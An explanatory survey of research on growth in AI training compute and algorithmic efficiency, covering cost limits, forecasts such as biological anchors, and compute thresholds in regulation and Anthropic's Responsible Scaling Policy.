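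They thought 16 months was too slow mainly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which older methods can reach with a little more compute. In their own estimates, the halving time depends heavily on the target, falling from 7.7 months at 60% top-1 accuracy (counting only the first guess) to 0.67 months at 88%. But AlexNet's top-1 accuracy is about 63%, and at that level their formula still gives less than eight months, so the choice of target can't explain the difference between the two studies. The difference more likely comes from using published results instead of retrained networks, or from the formula.

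For language models, the standard reference is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Their starting point was a scaling law in which the error falls as the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D rise. They then let each count for more as the years pass:

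loss = A / (N × e^(aY))^α + B / (D × e^(bY))^β

Y is the number of years since a base date, and a and b are the yearly rates at which algorithms improve the use of parameters and data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. The evidence was not enough to estimate a and b separately, but their sum was fairly stable. It implied that the compute needed for the same result halves every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year (1.8 to 6.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a matching range of two- to sixfold a year, from a 2024 study.

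Their rate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues were wary of that total because their data contained no saving of even 10,000-fold. Parker Whitfill later objected, more fundamentally, that the formula wrongly treats all laboratories as having equally good algorithms at a given date. Once this is corrected, the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, the paper's joint first author, called the objection a "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review of the evidence.

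### Faster estimates, and what they include

Newer studies use broad measures of ability instead of prediction error, and find faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on one scale. Epoch AI lists its main result as sixfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 across families of models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, fits a line for each level of ability through the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach it. Weighting the levels by judgment gives 60-fold a year. The median across levels is 16-fold, according to Epoch AI, and the author's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

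These rates partly reflect distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The usual count leaves out the larger model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of the training compute. In the 2020 study, Hernandez and Brown trained nearly every network from scratch on the same images, so neither better data nor distillation could inflate their result.

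Ho's own best guess in the review was that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold, counting the further training that teaches models to reason. He thought much of the gain came from better data. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach found some support for this in a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error as fast as possible. With the data held constant, the compute needed had fallen about 1.6-fold a year since 2019. With better data and better use of it included, the rate was about 2.2-fold, though he was unsure of the original model's training details.

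Some estimates agree more closely, but they don't all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, sets Ho and colleagues' result beside Dario Amodei's guess of fourfold a year and a threefold rate from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The threefold rate is for the cost of running models, not training them, so it can't confirm the other two. In October 2026, Tadepalli still found in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates of efficiency progress differed by an order of magnitude.

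### Do the gains depend on scale?

Multiplying physical compute by an efficiency gain is simplest if the gain is the same for small and large runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is. They removed modern features from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed for the same result. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before 2017, at a range of sizes.

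At small scale, all the improvements they tested saved 7.9-fold together. (Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7.) Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at a loose error target to 29-fold at a stricter one. Extended to the compute of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the gains were:

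- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
- 3.7-fold from better balancing model size against data
- 2.6-fold from everything else they counted

Together, the gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The transformer and the rebalancing, whose benefits both grow with scale, account for 88% of the total gain in logarithmic terms.

If that is right, the saving is a function of compute, f(C), and effective compute is C × f(C). The product still describes a given run correctly, but its two factors are not independent trends, because f rises when developers use more compute, even if nobody invents anything. The rate of improvement also depends on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues show that the efficiency of a series of ever-larger modern models rises by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all against ordinary transformers, over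 which the series has a constant twofold advantage.

This means the factor of 25 in the 7.5 million-fold estimate may be too low for the largest runs of 2018, if image classifiers behave as language models do. It also means a lab with a small budget would have gained much less than a large one from the same inventions.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The networks had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers at least five orders of magnitude. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning. Ho and colleagues had tried formulas in which the effect of scale changes over time, and these fitted their data almost as well as the simple formula, so published results aren't enough to answer the question.

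*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats the simple product as conclusively refuted, and sketches an extreme alternative in which better algorithms add nothing until there is enough compute to use them. That goes too far, since Gundlach found similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters in the training contest, with slightly larger gains in the smaller model. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms alone would not explain.

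## What do the trends imply for future AI, and how have they been used?

OpenAI treated the growth of training compute as a reason to prepare early for powerful AI. Critics replied that nobody could afford such growth for long, and that it suggested poor returns from the added compute. Training compute did stop doubling every 3.4 months, but well before budgets ran out. Forecasters have cited both studies directly, while most laws and company policies that measure training compute take a similar approach without drawing directly on the studies.

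### OpenAI's reading and Brockman's forecast

In 2018 OpenAI gave reasons why the trend could last several more years. Start-ups were designing chips specifically for AI, and researchers could combine methods for spreading a training run over many chips. The hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies also used more compute for inference than for training, so they could afford much larger training runs if the results justified them. But OpenAI also expected that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and that physics would limit their efficiency.

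Amodei and Hernandez thought it a mistake to count on growth in compute stopping soon, though they did not claim to know how long it would last. They argued that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains in capability made it critical to start work on safety and malicious use at once. Because their advice relied only on that chance, the end of the 3.4-month doubling does little to weaken it.

Greg Brockman went further on June 26, 2018, when he told a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years on proven hardware. He compared the growth so far to a phone battery that lasts 800 years instead of a day, and said five more years would extend that to 100 million years. His comparison implies a further increase of more than 100,000-fold by mid-2023. By mid-2025, the largest known training run, Grok 4, had used only about 3,000 times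 as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

In his more cautious written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he wrote that current methods allowed "substantial increases in compute each year" for at least five years. This was closer to what happened, although the record barely rose at first. He mainly asked governments to start measuring AI progress so that they could plan from forecasts instead of intuition. One member, Elizabeth Esty of Connecticut, remarked that the trend made Moore's law "look puny in comparison", then asked about ethics and diversity.

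### When would the money run out?

Two weeks after the hearing, Carey (2018) calculated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long anyone could pay for such growth. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. The final run alone would have cost $35 million at Google's public prices, but he assumed that Google's own costs were about a tenth of that.

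With a doubling time of 3.5 months, compute grows tenfold in just under a year. The price of compute was falling far more slowly, by a factor of ten every 4 to 12 years. Carey therefore estimated that the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, and asked when it would reach the most anyone might spend.

| Who pays | Ceiling for one run | Basis for the ceiling | Time to reach it |
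|---|---|---|---|
| A large technology company | $20 billion | Roughly a year's research budget at Amazon or Google | 3.7 to 4.6 years |
| The US government | $200 billion | 1% of GDP, about the share spent on the Manhattan Project | 4.9 to 6.0 years |

New hardware that made compute another 1,000 times cheaper would add three or four years. Carey therefore estimated that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most, and he stressed that it could stop sooner. Keeping it going much longer would require the whole economy to grow tenfold or more every year.

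He makes a small arithmetic error, treating 0.97 years per tenfold increase as 0.97 tenfold increases per year. With the correct figure, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. This brings each limit forward by three to six months but doesn't change his argument.

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser repeated the exercise for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Their report, also titled *AI and Compute*, came out in January 2022. Lohn and Musser used cloud prices, at which a petaflop/s-day cost about $450 on Google's chips running at full speed. GPT-3 would then have cost $1.65 million, though they thought $4.6 million more realistic. Extending the 3.4-month doubling at constant prices gave these dates:

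| Cost of the largest run | Date on the trend |
|---|---|
| Over $450 million | End of 2021 |
| The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo program, as a share of today's GDP (about $450 billion) | October 2024 |
| US GDP | June 2026 |

Cheaper compute would delay the last date only slightly, by five months if the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years and by eleven if it doubled every two. CSET got a similar result from the supply of chips. It estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. By December 2025, a single training run that kept to the trend would need every chip in every data centre for three years, and a tenfold error in the chip count would shift that date by only a year.

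Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years, and suspected that it already had. Their projection was generous to the trend because it assumed relatively little compute. It gives 20,000 petaflop/s-days for the date of GPT-3's release, about a fiftieth of what continued doubling from AlphaGo Zero would give. Starting from AlphaGo Zero would make all their dates about 19 months earlier.

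### What the largest runs have cost

Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts estimates from Epoch AI's database, puts the cost of the most expensive known training run up to July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars. The database has cost estimates for only some models, so it may miss a more expensive run. But even at Carey's slower rate of cost growth, the old trend would have required a run costing about $5.6 trillion by that month.

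According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the cost of the largest training runs is growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. That is tenfold every 2.6 years, at most about half the pace Carey expected. Epoch AI projects that if this growth continues, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

In Wallstreetcn's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, Cisco president Jeetu Patel puts the cost of training one frontier model much higher, at $3 billion to $5 billion. Cisco sells data-centre equipment, and Patel did not say what the figure includes. It looks more like a year's training budget than the cost of a final run. Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training all its models in 2025.

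Company budgets have passed Carey's $20 billion. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI raised its long-range projection for compute spending by $256 billion between February and July.

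Only a small part of such budgets goes into any one training run. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, but only about a tenth of that on the final training runs for released models, by Epoch AI's estimate. Carey underestimated how much a company would spend on compute, but overestimated the share that would go into a single model.

Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that the trend could not last, but their cost limits don't explain why it ended when it did, because the record stalled while the largest training runs still cost millions of dollars, not billions. Lohn and Musser were also too pessimistic about later growth in compute. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, whereas they had expected future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. They thought the main obstacle to larger models was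 arguably the difficulty of coordinating so many processors.

### Could construction times slow growth?

In 2025, Epoch AI made a newer case for a slowdown, based on time as well as money. A lab can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about six months, building a very large data centre takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. Each tenfold increase in a lab's compute therefore adds roughly a year between planning a project and using it. Investors also want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next, which adds further delay.

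OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI adjusts the date to about 2035 to account for lead times. The size of the delay is a rough guess, and Epoch AI says the true effect could be half as large.

Spending has not slowed so far. OpenAI's budget tripled in 2026, and Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. In August 2026 Epoch AI judged financing unlikely to be the immediate limit, though it had found in June that the largest cloud companies' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow. None of this refutes the forecast, which is about a lab's total stock of compute. Epoch AI expected that labs could keep enlarging their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their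 chips for training.

Chip production gives a better reason to expect slower growth. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, while the compute used to train the largest language models is growing fivefold. Developers have closed part of the gap by training for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI thinks training runs may stop getting longer around 2027. The leading labs can also take a larger share of the world's AI chips, but only until they use most of them. After that, Epoch AI argues, keeping up the pace would require dramatic economic changes.

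### Does faster growth mean lower returns?

Many readers took OpenAI's graph as a sign that powerful AI was closer than they had thought. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a post he revised in February 2019, Ben Garfinkel argued that it could equally suggest that powerful AI was further away. People already knew how much progress AI had made, so if compute had grown much faster than they had assumed, each unit of compute must have achieved less. The growth would also be harder to sustain, for the reasons Carey had given. If progress depended mainly on compute, it would probably slow soon, at a disappointing level.

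Garfinkel thought this should be the default reading. When drug companies spend more and more on research but discover new drugs at the same rate, observers worry about the future of drug research. He thought anyone who treats AI differently needs to explain why.

*On AI and Compute*, a 2019 forum post, answered him with a simple equation:

capability = compute × algorithms

If compute turns out to be larger than expected, a person must lower their estimate of how good the algorithms are or, if they are unsure how capable current systems are, raise their estimate of that capability. The post's author accepted that lowering the estimate of algorithms was the better default, but still expected fast progress because training runs would soon use as much compute as a human brain does while growing up.

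Garfinkel had anticipated this reply. He said it requires a believable estimate of the brain's computation, a trend that lasts long enough to reach it, and a reason to think that this much compute would be nearly enough. He doubted that anyone could make all three convincing. The first is hard to establish. Carey's own figures for simulating a brain for 18 years range from 200 to 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days, with a median of about 7 million. Had the old trend continued, the largest training run would have passed the median by early 2022. GPT-6 Astra, at nearly 10^27 operations, or about 11 million petaflop/s-days, probably passed it in 2026. But passing it implies human-level learning only if the AI's algorithms and data are as good as a human's.

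Hernandez had commented on a draft of Garfinkel's post. He told Koehler and colleagues that the compute trend had moved him modestly towards expecting faster progress, and agreed that progress would slow if compute was driving it and the growth stopped. He still leaned towards faster progress because capabilities might appear suddenly once there is enough compute. The methods behind AlexNet had existed for ten or twenty years before computers were fast enough for them. He also thought that human brains were mostly chimpanzee brains scaled up about fourfold, though he noted that others dispute this. He reasoned that if a fourfold increase can matter that much, a tenfold increase could easily cross an important threshold, and nobody knows where the thresholds are.

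Hernandez said this argument is more a case for wide uncertainty than for fast progress. He thought the best case for slow progress was that researchers may be measuring the wrong problems, while breakthroughs on the important ones, such as the transformer, arrive only every several years. He wanted people to give weight to both views. When Koehler asked whether results were keeping pace with inputs, Hernandez said AI had gone from having almost no economic value to improving Google's search engine. He also cited private investment in AI start-ups, which rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, but Koehler objected that investment is close to being another measure of input.

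Later events weakened Garfinkel's forecast more than his reasoning. Record compute stalled after 2017, but progress continued without much larger training runs. GPT-3 used at most about twice AlphaGo Zero's compute, yet it could write news articles that people mistook for human work. Garfinkel's point about returns still holds for anyone who judges capability from the systems themselves, because faster growth in inputs doesn't make those systems any better than they already look.

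### Use in forecasting

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" for Open Philanthropy, which estimated when developers would be able to afford a training run as large as various biological benchmarks, such as the computation a brain performs in a lifetime. Cotra combined forecasts of the price of compute, spending and algorithmic progress. For algorithmic progress, she cited the 16-month halving time from Hernandez and Brown's efficiency study, but assumed a longer one of two to three years.

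In 2022 Epoch AI replaced Cotra's compute forecast with an extension of historical trends. It reran Carey's cost analysis using Sevilla and colleagues' data, in which training compute doubled about every six months. Epoch AI estimated that this pace could last about 8, 12 or 18 years, depending on how quickly hardware improved, and that growth would then fall back towards Moore's law. It weighted these cases at 75%, 20% and 5%. Assuming no algorithmic progress, it projected that the largest training run would pass Cotra's median benchmark around August 2046, with a 95% interval of 2039 to 2060.

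Epoch AI called these projections, not predictions, but the one for 2025 can now be checked. Its median was about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with an upper bound of 1.4 × 10^26. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26, about six times the median. OpenAI's trend line was far too high for 2025, and Epoch AI's projection, which was designed to avoid that mistake, was too low.

Other forecasters have used the 2018 study more loosely. An entrant in an essay contest on the forecasting site Metaculus began with OpenAI's graph and asked what would follow if the trend continued. *Transformative AI and Compute [Summary]* divides the problem into compute costs, spending and algorithmic progress, as Cotra does, but that shared structure alone is not evidence that OpenAI influenced it.

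### Academic funding and Green AI

In the 2019 addendum, Sastry and colleagues made one policy recommendation based on the trend, that governments consider giving academic AI researchers more money because some of their work was becoming expensive. Hernandez later made the case more strongly, arguing that academics who lack compute can't check what industrial labs publish and drift towards different questions. He compared compute to particle accelerators, which he did not want only private companies to own.

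The United States moved in this direction when Congress provided for a task force on a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing and data for researchers. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot in January 2024. Nothing in this sequence shows that OpenAI's recommendation led to either step. The documented link is CSET's report, in which Lohn and Musser used both OpenAI studies to advise the task force. They argued that efficiency had improved only 25-fold while compute grew 300,000-fold, so better algorithms could not easily make up for slower growth in compute. They also argued that the public resource could not match the big labs' compute, so it should train researchers to write efficient algorithms as well. CSET later surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and again questioned whether compute was the best policy tool.

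In their 2019 paper *Green AI*, Roy Schwartz and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI cited OpenAI's 300,000-fold figure and objected to the growth in compute because of its carbon emissions and because it shut out researchers without large budgets. They wanted researchers to report the number of operations behind each result, and journals and conferences to reward efficiency as well as accuracy. A year later, Hernandez and Brown measured efficiency in much the same unit, although they were interested in forecasting rather than emissions.

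### Compute thresholds in law and company policy

Several governments now use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26. These rules are based on the quantity that OpenAI measured in 2018, but they don't cite its study, and legislators could have chosen the same measure without it.

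The efficiency study implies that any fixed compute threshold will miss increasingly capable models as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given result falls 2.7-fold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, then after three years a run of 10^25 operations will achieve what once took about 2 × 10^26. The EU's law lets the European Commission change its threshold in response to such improvements.

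Anthropic built the adjustment into its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for testing and securing its models. The first version, in September 2023, required new safety evaluations whenever effective compute rose fourfold, and at least every three months. Anthropic defined effective compute much as Hernandez and Brown had. The October 2024 version kept the fourfold trigger but applied it only in domains relevant to the risks, and added a second trigger for six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since then, so both versions may be out of date.

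The policy resembles the Foresight work more closely than the laws do, and Anthropic's founders included Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish. The work therefore plausibly influenced the policy directly, though the policy does not credit it. How often the policy's trigger is reached depends on how fast both training compute and efficiency grow. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency 2.7-fold, effective compute rises about 13-fold a year, and a developer that keeps pace will cross a fourfold threshold roughly every six months.
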